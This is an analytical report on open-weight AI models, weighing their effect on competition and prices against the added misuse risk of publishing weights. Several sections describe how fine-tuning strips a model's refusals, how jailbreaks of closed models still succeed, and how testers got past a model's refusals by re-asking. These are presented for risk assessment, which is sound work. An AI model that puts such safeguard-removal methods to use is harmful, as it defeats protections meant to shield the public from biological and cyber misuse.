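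If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing models as strong as K3, American start-ups would lose the next generation of weights whether or not Washington had banned them, so less of their exclusion could be attributed to an American rule. That possibility also gives start-ups that oppose a ban a reason to want another supplier.

The House committees' first recommendation is to build an American alternative, which Uren considers a better idea than just obstructing the Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute suggests giving the leading laboratories the legal protection they want, so that they can cooperate against distillation and other threats, if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule after independent risk tests. A schedule would let a start-up plan a product around the next release, which it can't do when American companies publish weights only occasionally.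 The laboratories would have to accept competition from hosts selling the laboratories' own older models at close to the cost of computing, so the legal protection would need to be worth a great deal to them.

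## What the evidence shows about competition

A rule that removes open-weight models from the market raises prices only if those models hold prices down now. Data from 2026 suggest that they do for routine work, but much less for the hardest and most expensive work. There is little sign that safety laws have reduced open releases, but current laws spare most open-weight developers, so this is weak evidence of what stricter laws would do.

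### Usage and spending

OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models from different companies. According to the newspaper Dawn, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% in January 2026 to 33% in June, and DeepSeek took the lead. In the week of 5 to 11 October, Chinese AI companies received 48% of requests and the three American companies 40.3%, according to the Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). DeepSeek had 24.5% and Anthropic about 4%.

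*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that OpenRouter had handled by November 2025 and found that open-weight models processed about a third of the total by the end of that year. Their share jumped when a strong model such as DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2 appeared and stayed up after the first weeks, which suggests that customers were using the models for real work and not just trying them. Chinese open-weight models rose from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. The team came from OpenRouter and a16z, and included Anjney Midha, the a16z partner who had argued for zero liability for model developers. The team's interest in the subject is a reason to be careful with its interpretation of the data, but it doesn't change the token counts.

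OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) warns that its data cover neither the whole market nor use of a developer's own API. The data leave out a bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic, a ChatGPT subscriber, and a hospital that runs Qwen on its own machines. People who sign up for a service that makes switching easy are also likely to switch more than other customers do. The rankings count tokens, not spending. Some models write longer answers than others, and some versions are free, including one of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra that ranked ninth in mid-September.

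Counting tokens instead of requests can give a completely different result. For the same October week in which requests were nearly even, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, puts Chinese models at 86.74 trillion tokens and American ones at 18.97 trillion. Those figures add up to only 61% of the week's 172 trillion tokens, so the national totals evidently leave out many less popular models. Chinese models are also not all open-weight, since Alibaba keeps some of its strongest ones closed.

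Vercel, a cloud company that runs a similar service, also publishes what its customers spend. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) shows open-weight models gaining a large share of usage but a small share of spending.

| 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |

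In Vercel's July data, Anthropic received 65% of spending and processed 30% of tokens. Among coding agents, the largest use, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of tokens, while Anthropic received more than 80% of spending. Vercel values tokens at list prices, so its spending figures don't reflect discounts. Its open-weight category includes only four Chinese laboratories that serve their own models, so it probably understates the open-weight share.

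Competition can be strong even when a competitor has a small share of spending. A company that sells at cost earns little, but it can still force everyone else to charge less. Changes in closed developers' prices are therefore a better test of competition than shares of spending.

### What happened to prices

The average price that Vercel's customers paid per token fell by 13.6% in July because customers moved work to cheaper models, not because developers cut the prices of existing ones. If customers had kept using June's mix of models, the average price would hardly have changed. Some of the work went to closed models. OpenAI's average price fell by 42% from June because 85% of its additional volume went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in the GPT-5 family.

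Anthropic's tokens cost 4.4 times the average for all other laboratories, up from 3.4 times in June. Part of that increase reflects changes in which models customers bought. The other laboratories' average falls when their customers buy cheaper models, and Anthropic's new and popular Fable 5 had just returned to the market. Still, Anthropic could hardly have kept nearly two thirds of the spending at such a premium if open-weight models were close substitutes for Claude. Vercel concludes that buyers first decide how capable a model a task needs, then look for the cheapest model that qualifies.

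Two open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, began to cross that line in the summer. They sell for more than eleven times DeepSeek's rate per token and account for all of the increase in open-weight spending. The four largest closed laboratories had held at least 93% of spending for seven months, but their combined share fell to 89% in July, with Google losing the most. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth, whereas nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the model that alarmed investors in January 2025. "Nobody" is an exaggeration, but Vercel's spending figures are consistent with the contrast they draw.

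By October DeepSeek charged as little as $0.15 per million input tokens, compared with $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The Dong-A Ilbo reports that American companies were responding with cheaper models of their own. That is a competitive response, but open weights may not be the only cause, because closed developers also undercut each other, as Meta did with Muse Spark 1.1, and running a model gets cheaper every year. DeepSeek raised its prices significantly in August and still led the rankings in October, so its earlier prices had been well below what many customers would pay.

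In June 2026, a Commerce Department order created something close to an experiment by taking Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for about three weeks. When the model came back, its daily volume on Vercel returned almost exactly to the old level, but nine in ten of the teams using it had not used it before. Most of the earlier customers had apparently found an acceptable substitute. It matters a great deal whether that was an open-weight model, a GPT model or Anthropic's own Opus, and Vercel's routing records would show which.

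The same order makes the OpenRouter figures harder to interpret, because Dawn found that restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI increased interest in open models. But the restrictions cannot explain most of the shift, since open-weight models had nearly tripled their share on Vercel between April and June and gained again in July, when Fable 5 was back on sale. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) also reports that companies were moving to cheaper Chinese models before Kimi K3 appeared.

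### A lag of four months or more

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

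The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking and about seven months for judging the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into seven or eight. Some of that difference may arise because private testers often reach Chinese models through outside hosts, which may serve degraded versions.

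A four-month lead over open-weight models lets closed developers offer a premium product almost all the time. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, so by the time an open-weight developer matches one version, a newer one is on sale. Open weights limit the price of abilities that are a few months old but have little effect on the price of the newest ones, which is consistent with the spending data.

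A restriction could also raise customers' costs by lengthening the time open models take to catch up with closed ones, even if every open-weight developer stayed in business. Suppose a company pays $1 million a month for a closed model and could do the same work for a seventh of that once an open model catches up, which is roughly the price difference Vercel reports. Each month of waiting costs the company about $857,000, so a rule that lengthened the lag from four months to eight would cost it about $3.4 million for each generation of models.

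### NTIA's warning in 2024

In 2024, the US telecommunications agency NTIA predicted in *Competition, Innovation, and Research* that open weights were unlikely to have a substantial effect on the market for the most advanced models, because so few organisations could afford to train one. Meta, for example, planned to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of that year, while leading universities had hundreds. NTIA thought open weights might make the market for applications more competitive, but warned that they could create the perception of more competition while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff. It also noted that open-weight developers usually don't see how people use their models, so they lack that data when they try to improve the next model.

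The prediction about advanced models now looks too pessimistic. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computation used for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Within six months of GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of its score, so a newcomer did not need Meta's budget to get that far. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also now sell access to their own models, which gives them some of the usage data that NTIA thought they would lack.

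There is more support for the warning that open-weight models can make the market look more competitive than it is. Many companies can host the current Kimi model, but only Moonshot decides whether there will be another. Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for more than 90% of July's growth in open-weight spending on Vercel. The group of developers has widened. Aubakirova and colleagues found that no open-weight model held more than a quarter of open-weight tokens by late 2025, whereas two DeepSeek models had earlier held over half. But the group is still small, mostly Chinese, and dependent on chips that the US government is trying to keep from it.

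### Releases before and after the laws

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's SB 53 in January 2026. These laws are mainly aimed at a few dozen large models, so a count of all open projects is no use for judging their effect. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* gives one such count, citing more than 5 million AI-related projects on GitHub by late 2025, up from a million in 2020.

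Epoch AI's index includes at least five open-weight models released from August to December 2025 and at least four from January to April 2026, or about one a month. The table lists open-weight models with successively higher scores, each next to a closed model released before it.

| Open-weight model | Release | Score | Training compute (FLOP) | Closed model and score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
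| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 142.2 | 4.0 × 10^24 | o3, 147.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (updated) | July 2025 | 145.8 | 4.8 × 10^24 | Grok 4, 147.4 | 1.6 |
| *EU duties begin* | August 2025 | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.5 | 7.0 |
| *SB 53 takes effect* | January 2026 | | | | |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10^24 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | 6.0 |
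| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | Not estimated | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 6.1 |

The gap widened in the months after the EU's duties began, but this is weak evidence that regulation was the cause. The scores are uncertain by several points in each direction, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro was an unusually large improvement. The EU's duties also had little force at first, because the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. SB 53 had no visible effect on open releases after it came into force, and Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all published stronger models during 2026.

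Training compute provides a slightly better test. Open-source developers lose their European exemption above 10^25 FLOP, so those who want to keep it have a reason to stop just below that threshold. The open-weight models in the table used about half that much compute or less, both before and after August 2025. Chinese laboratories' shortage of chips explains this pattern at least as well as European law does. But Meta and Nvidia both released models above the threshold in 2024, and the figures don't show whether American developers stayed below it afterwards by choice.

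SB 53 could hardly have reduced open-weight releases. Nobody is known to have published the weights of a model above its threshold before the law took effect, and the developers it covers can still publish small models freely, as Google did with Gemma 4 in April 2026. An unchanged release rate therefore shows that the thresholds and exemptions are working as intended, but not what effect SB 1047's rules on derivative models, or a mandatory test of the modified weights, would have had.

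### Why developers held models back

Critics of regulation most often cite Meta's treatment of Europe. In July 2024, Meta said that European regulation was too unpredictable. Its September 2024 licence for Llama 3.2 barred people living in the EU and companies based there from using the models that process images, although Europeans could use products that others built with them. Llama 4, released in April 2025, carried a similar exclusion.

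The regulation was mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and not a safety rule. Meta wanted to train on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, and in June 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked it to wait. Meta still planned to release the models in the United Kingdom, whose privacy law is nearly identical, so its problem was less the text of the law than how it expected regulators to apply it. The dispute also led Meta to postpone its AI assistant, a closed service, in Europe. The episode is good evidence that legal uncertainty can keep an open-weight model out of a region, but poor evidence that safety rules single out open weights. Meta published Muse Glimmer a year after the AI Act's duties began, under a licence that excludes nobody.

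Tencent's December 2024 licence for its video model HunyuanVideo excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Tencent gave no reason in the licence, but the law seems a likely reason, since all three jurisdictions have strict privacy law and two have new AI legislation. An exclusion like this burdens the developer very little, since it doesn't have to remove a feature or build a separate version. It burdens European users more, particularly companies that can't risk breaching a licence.

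Other developers held models back for reasons that had little to do with any statute:

- **OpenAI** postponed its open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests, pointing out that it could not take the weights back. It published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August, three days after the EU's duties began.
- **Meta** announced a very large model, Llama 4 Behemoth, in April 2025 and then delayed it. The Wall Street Journal reported that its engineers were struggling to make it good enough.
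- **Alibaba** kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025 while it went on publishing smaller models. It rents out computing power, and a flagship that customers can get from only one cloud helps it do that.
- **Meta** withheld the weights of Muse Spark in April 2026 over safety concerns and began charging for access in July.

The last case is the hardest to classify because the developer had both a safety concern and a new source of revenue as reasons to close the model. SB 53 and the AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply whether a model is open or closed, though closing it can make them easier to perform. Epoch AI's speculative estimate puts Qwen3-Max above the AI Act's threshold. On these facts, the commercial explanation is stronger for Alibaba. Meta's worry about misuse of Muse Spark may have been real, but no law in force required the company to act on it.

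### A model of openness rules

Qiu and colleagues built their game, which helped earlier to explain why weaker developers publish more, to study regulation. Before the developer chooses its openness ω, it bargains with the specialist firm that will adapt its model over δ, the developer's share of closed revenue. The specialist then decides how far to raise the model's starting performance, α₀, by fine-tuning, which costs it more the less open the model is. If revenue equals final performance, the specialist's best choice is

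α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2

where α₁ is performance after fine-tuning and c the cost of running the model. With θ as the regulator's threshold for open source and p as the penalty for falling below it, the developer's profit is

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p (if ω < θ)

with ε again the return in reputation. The cost of preparing a release, α₀ω, grows with the power of the model.

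This example uses δ = 0.5, ε = 0.1, c = 0.05 and a rule that counts a model as open when ω is at least 0.5.

| | Strong model (α₀ = 1) | Weak model (α₀ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance after fine-tuning, if half open | 1.18 | 0.28 |
| Developer's profit if almost fully closed, before the penalty | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| Developer's profit if half open | −0.18 | 0.027 |

A penalty of 0.02 is enough to make the weak model's developer open it, and the specialist then nearly triples its performance. The strong model's developer would pay any penalty up to 0.45 rather than open its model, and would leave the market if the penalty were higher.

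The illustration holds δ fixed, but in the paper the two firms take the regulation into account when they bargain. Qiu and colleagues find that for weak models, some combinations of threshold and penalty leave both firms better off than they would be without regulation. For stronger models, a threshold the developer is willing to meet transfers profit from the developer to the specialist and improves the final product. If the threshold is too demanding and the penalty too severe, the developer withdraws. They conclude that regulators should adjust openness rules as models improve.

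None of this shows that safety rules shut out open-weight developers, because the penalty in the game falls on closed models. The game could easily be changed to penalize open models instead, and the illustration gives a hint of the result. The weak model's developer is nearly indifferent, with only 0.02 between its two options, so even a small burden on open release could determine its choice. The strong model's developer is so much better off closed that such a burden wouldn't affect it. Small burdens would therefore matter most to the challengers who now publish their models.

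The game has no rival developers, so it leaves out the mechanism that the foreclosure argument depends on, which is losing customers to a competitor. It treats openness as good in itself and omits harm from misuse, as the paper acknowledges. It also represents openness as a single number, although publishing weights and publishing training data have very different effects. Stronger AI models tend to be more closed, as the game predicts, but other explanations would also produce that pattern.

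### What the GDPR did to smaller firms

The GDPR took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) compares the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after that date for services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after enforcement began, the websites used 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to drop small ones, and concentration among the vendors rose by 17%. The concentration index adds up the squares of companies' market shares, so it rises when large companies gain at the expense of small ones. Google and Facebook gained relative share.

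This happened although the GDPR applies to Google as much as to a small advertising firm. The websites chose which vendors to keep, and when they had to worry about vendors' compliance, a large, familiar vendor was the safe choice. A bank choosing between a hosted GPT model and an open-weight model from a small laboratory could reason the same way. But by the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration were back near their old levels in most categories. The exception was advertising vendors, which regulators had watched most closely.

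Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found larger effects. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Using an economic model of the market, they estimate that the law reduces both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. Nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become popular, so some of the missing ones would have been hits.

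Both studies mainly compare outcomes before and after one date, so other changes at the time, such as a change in Google's own policies, could explain part of the result. The researchers estimated the loss to consumers with an economic model rather than observing it. Neither study includes the value of better privacy, just as a study of prices would not include the attacks that a safety rule prevents.

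The GDPR is most comparable to an AI rule that covers everyone, since it applied even to tiny firms, which SB 53's expensive duties do not. A hobbyist may abandon an app over a few hundred dollars of legal work, but a company that has spent $14 million on computing won't abandon a model for that. The evidence on apps is therefore more useful for predicting what might happen to the many people who fine-tune models if a legislature extended developers' duties to them. For the effects of liability, the evidence on websites is a better guide, because customers would decide whose models look safe enough to use.

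### Data that would settle the question

The evidence on prices does not show how many customers a closed developer would lose by charging slightly more. Suppose it sells a million units at $10 each and each unit costs $4 to provide, so it earns $6 million. At $11 it earns $7 per unit, so the increase raises profit unless it loses more than 14% of its sales. If more customers than that would leave, mostly for open-weight models, then open weights are holding the price down. If they would go to another closed developer, a ban on open weights would have little effect on the price. The routing services OpenRouter and Vercel could use customers' choices after each price change or outage to estimate how many would leave and where they would go. A competition authority could demand the same records from the developers, along with actual invoices. The developers' records matter more because the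 routing services' customers switch unusually easily.

Researchers will not be able to tell from release counts for years whether a safety law has reduced the number of strong open-weight models. If developers typically published ten such models in half a year, the count would often be seven or thirteen by chance alone. To distinguish a 30% fall from chance, a researcher would need roughly 75 releases before the law and 53 after it.

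Records of individual decisions would be more informative. When a developer withholds a model or excludes a region, it could state which legal duty was responsible, what compliance would have cost and whether it had planned to publish. Internal documents would be more reliable than public statements, since a company that wants weaker laws has a reason to blame the existing ones. Researchers could also compare developers just above and just below a regulatory threshold, or compare one developer's releases in places with different rules. Meta's plans for Britain and the EU made the second comparison possible in 2024. Neither comparison is possible for the strictest proposals, because no legislature has yet put them into force.

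## How much riskier it is to release the weights

Open-weight models may hold prices down and still be too dangerous to publish. Supporters of stricter rules point out that a developer can't recall a published model, stop people from removing its safeguards or see how they use it. The added danger depends on what the model can do and what an attacker could already get elsewhere. Researchers have fairly good evidence on hacking, because they can let models attack simulated networks. The evidence on biology is weaker, since most of it comes from models' answers to written questions.

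### What a developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If somebody found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it.

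Suppose a fault causes $1 million of harm a month. If the model is closed and its developer fixes the fault after a month, the harm stops at $1 million. If the model is open-weight and people keep using the faulty version for two years, the harm reaches $24 million. A developer can also release a closed model's weights later but can't recall them once they are out, so waiting keeps both options open, though users go without the weights in the meantime.

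Removing a model from the main hosting sites is still a significant barrier to casual offenders, though not to a motivated attacker, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. Closed weights can also be stolen, and the stolen model would be more capable than an open one. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

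A person who runs a downloaded model can switch off any filters around it. That leaves only the model's own refusals, which fine-tuning can remove. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) confirmed this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained the company's own gpt-oss-120b until it refused almost no harmful requests, and it did as well as before on ordinary tests.

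Most criminals could not remove a model's safeguards themselves, but they can download a model from which someone else has removed them. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, even when the data is harmless and commonly used, according to research cited in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Bengio and colleagues found that attempts to get around the refusals of closed models also still succeed at a high rate, but the developers of those models can at least notice and respond.

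An open-weight developer sees none of this, so the risk is hard to measure. If the police rarely hear of crimes committed with open text models, criminals may rarely use them, or they may use them without anyone noticing. The clearest documented harm comes from open-weight image models. Modified versions have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues.

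### Marginal risk as a procedure

A list of bad things that people could do with a model doesn't show that publishing it would make them more likely. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Their procedure has these main steps:

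1. Name the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk, without the release.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Estimate how much risk the release adds despite those defences.
5. Work out what it would cost to defend against the addition.

In a hypothetical country, criminals using the tools they already have make 400 serious attempts a year to break into hospitals' computers and demand a ransom. Backups, software updates and security staff stop 90% of these attempts, so 40 succeed. A developer is considering publishing a model that is good at finding weaknesses in hospital software. Tests suggest that the model would attract more criminals and make each attempt harder to stop.

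| | Attempts a year | Share stopped | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the release | 400 | 90% | 40 |
| With the release, same defences | 500 | 85% | 75 |
| With the release, better defences | 500 | 92% | 40 |

If a successful attack costs $2 million, the 35 additional attacks cost $70 million a year. Suppose the hospitals could prevent them by spending $30 million a year on faster updates, perhaps using the same model to find the weaknesses first. The release would then cost the hospitals $30 million a year once the better defences were running. If the defences took six months to install, the hospitals would also lose $35 million to additional attacks in the meantime. The developer could prevent that loss by giving the hospitals the model six months before everyone else.

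The answer also depends on what other developers will do. If a competitor is certain to publish an equally capable model three months later, this release causes only three months of additional attacks, or about nine in total, instead of 35 every year.

Few developers have gone through all the steps. In a joint framework from the safety group Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what is already available. They think a release adds very little risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply. Z.ai benefits from this view because it publishes open-weight models, although Tse and colleagues also call for stricter capability limits on open models than on closed ones.

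### When small additions accumulate

Bengio and colleagues record a serious objection to judging releases by marginal risk. Small increases can add up to a large one even if each release looks acceptable. Suppose ten developers publish models one after another, and each raises the number of successful hospital attacks by 8%. A regulator that allowed any increase below 10% would approve all ten, and attacks would rise from 40 a year to about 86. The regulator's mistake is comparing each model with the one released just before it, which treats all the earlier increases as normal.

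Measuring each release against a baseline from a fixed date would show the total increase in attacks. If the regulator allowed attacks to rise no more than 50% above the original 40, the sixth release would break the limit. The sixth developer could fairly complain that its model raised attacks by no larger a percentage than the first did. Such a rule gives the whole allowance to whoever publishes earliest, usually an established company. The baseline also becomes less meaningful as criminals and hospitals change their methods for reasons unrelated to AI.

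Tse and colleagues prefer a limit that depends on how much risk society can absorb, so a model that is too dangerous today might be acceptable after defences improve. In the hospital example, the regulator might set a ceiling of 60 successful attacks a year and permit more releases as hospitals get better at stopping attacks. Wallace and colleagues likewise warn developers to consider absolute risk alongside marginal risk, because a series of releases that each add little risk could together raise it to a dangerous level.

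The right baseline also depends on who is deciding. A single developer can reasonably take its competitors' releases as given, since it doesn't control them. A legislature's rule would determine whether those releases happen, so it should compare a country in which all ten developers publish with one in which none does. Its baseline should still include models it can't stop, such as those from foreign laboratories, so a strong Chinese model can lower the marginal risk of an American release without making either model safe.

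### OpenAI's worst-case test in biology

Developers of open-weight models used to test how often a model refused dangerous requests, but that is a poor measure of risk when anyone can retrain the model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, trained it on biology problems and taught it to search the web more effectively.

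The team tested the retrained model on four sets of questions, one each on planning a biological attack, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, troubleshooting experiments, and tacit knowledge (the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down). The model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three. It beat the experts' approximate score on planning but scored below the experts on finding mistakes. In four more tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

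OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in making known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the same about the retrained gpt-oss. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss, so OpenAI decided that publishing it would add little risk.

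The comparison with other open models probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models in the same way. The comparison with o3 may understate it. They tested a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get from the public version with enough tricks. A real attacker would have faced refusals and might have lost the account, so o3 was less useful to him than its scores suggest, while a published gpt-oss would be exactly as useful as its scores suggest.

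OpenAI was also testing its own product, although SecureBio provided some outside evidence. Most of the questions were harmless substitutes for the real task, and nobody tried to make anything in a laboratory. Still, this kind of testing was much better than counting refusals, and it cost OpenAI far less than training the model.

The result is more than a year old. Bengio and colleagues note that during 2025, several companies released closed models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners make biological weapons. Open models were then less than a year behind closed ones on general tests, so some open-weight models of 2026 may have reached the level that worried those companies. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models could reach it if progress continued. Repeating their experiment on Kimi K3 or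 GLM-5.3 would be much more informative for regulators than the original is now.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

If people can retrain a model to use dangerous knowledge, a developer might do better to make sure the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this with EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Some models learned from all the text. For the others, a program first searched the text for terms connected with dangerous biology. The strictest filter discarded every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main collection. A milder filter sent some of those documents to a small AI classifier, which kept the ones it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used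 for training.

The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder version of a weapons-related biology test, and the team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The team then fine-tuned the models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier protections had failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid another safeguard the team tried, but it did not undo the filtering.

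This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to publish weights safely, but the attack was cheap. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which costs about $100 at $3 an hour per chip. The smallest budget that fits OpenAI's imagined attacker is $1 million, 10,000 times as much, and the filtered models might not survive an attack on that scale. They were also small and far from the best of their size, and the test measured knowledge of facts rather than the ability to plan an experiment.

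Filtering is also weak against an attacker who supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding a second safeguard could make this harder, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. They point out that a person who can find the passage with a search engine could read it without the model, so the model adds only limited help. This is less reassuring when that person is a beginner who finds the right paper but needs somebody to explain it.

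Filtering worked less well for OpenAI. It filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the share of several biology collections, yet the model's knowledge of biology still matched what its general ability would predict. Casper and colleagues conclude that the results depend on how developers filter the data. Halving the material on a subject probably leaves a large model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of it, including many harmless documents.

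### Protections that outlast publication

The table combines what Casper and colleagues and Tse and colleagues report about the main technical protections.

| Protection | What happens to it after publication |
|---|---|
| Filters that check requests and answers | Anyone who runs the model can switch them off, though they still prevent accidents |
| Training the model to refuse | Cheap fine-tuning removes it |
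| "Unlearning", or training meant to erase knowledge | It often hides the knowledge, and further training brings it back |
| Leaving dangerous text out of the training data | It lasts longest, but the model can still use text that a user supplies |
| Separate modules for dangerous skills, which the developer keeps | It is promising, but researchers have shown it only in small models |
| Hidden marks that identify copies of a model | They help investigators, but a determined user can remove them |

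Filtering seems to work best when it targets a whole field of science. Casper and colleagues find that it works poorly for narrow topics and for attitudes, such as a willingness to write insults. They regard its use against hacking as an open question, because attack and defence draw on the same knowledge.

They also accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make removing it expensive. That can still help, because if restoring a dangerous ability costs $1 million instead of $200, most criminals will give up, and an attacker with the money may be able to get the ability another way. A developer who claims that a safeguard survives release should therefore say how much an attacker would have to spend to break it.

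Developers can do more to reduce risk before they publish the weights. In August 2026, Z.ai cited dual-use risks and first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security companies, then offered wider access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders a head start and caused some delay, but it does not make the model safer once the weights are public.

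### Hacking and the months before open models catch up

In the 2025 study, retraining gpt-oss made much less difference to its performance in hacking than in biology. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 security puzzles, then tested it on harder ones written for professionals. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. No model could break into any of the simulated company networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so retraining had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from poor planning, such as giving up early or losing track of time, and more hacking training did not fix that.

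By July 2026 open models had improved a great deal. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with earlier closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from beginner level, assuming some technical background, to security expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

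AISI also placed the models in a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI puts the overall gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it found for most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro is further behind than the upper figure suggests, because it got less far in the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not the best closed model of its time.

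The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-defended bank. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and an attacker would. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again.

Open models also make attacks cheaper. At advertised prices, one full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek's model 71 times for the price of one attempt with Claude. Repeated attempts are most useful when the attacker is searching a copy of a program for flaws in private. Wallace and colleagues note that repeated attempts against a live system are likely to give him away.

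The gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. A company with access to the best closed model can look for weaknesses before criminals have an equally good model without safeguards. Suppose a new closed model makes it possible to find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders repair 15% of the remaining flaws each month. About 520 would be left after four months, 320 after seven, and 200 after ten. A shorter gap therefore leaves attackers many more flaws to use, even if open models never overtake closed ones.

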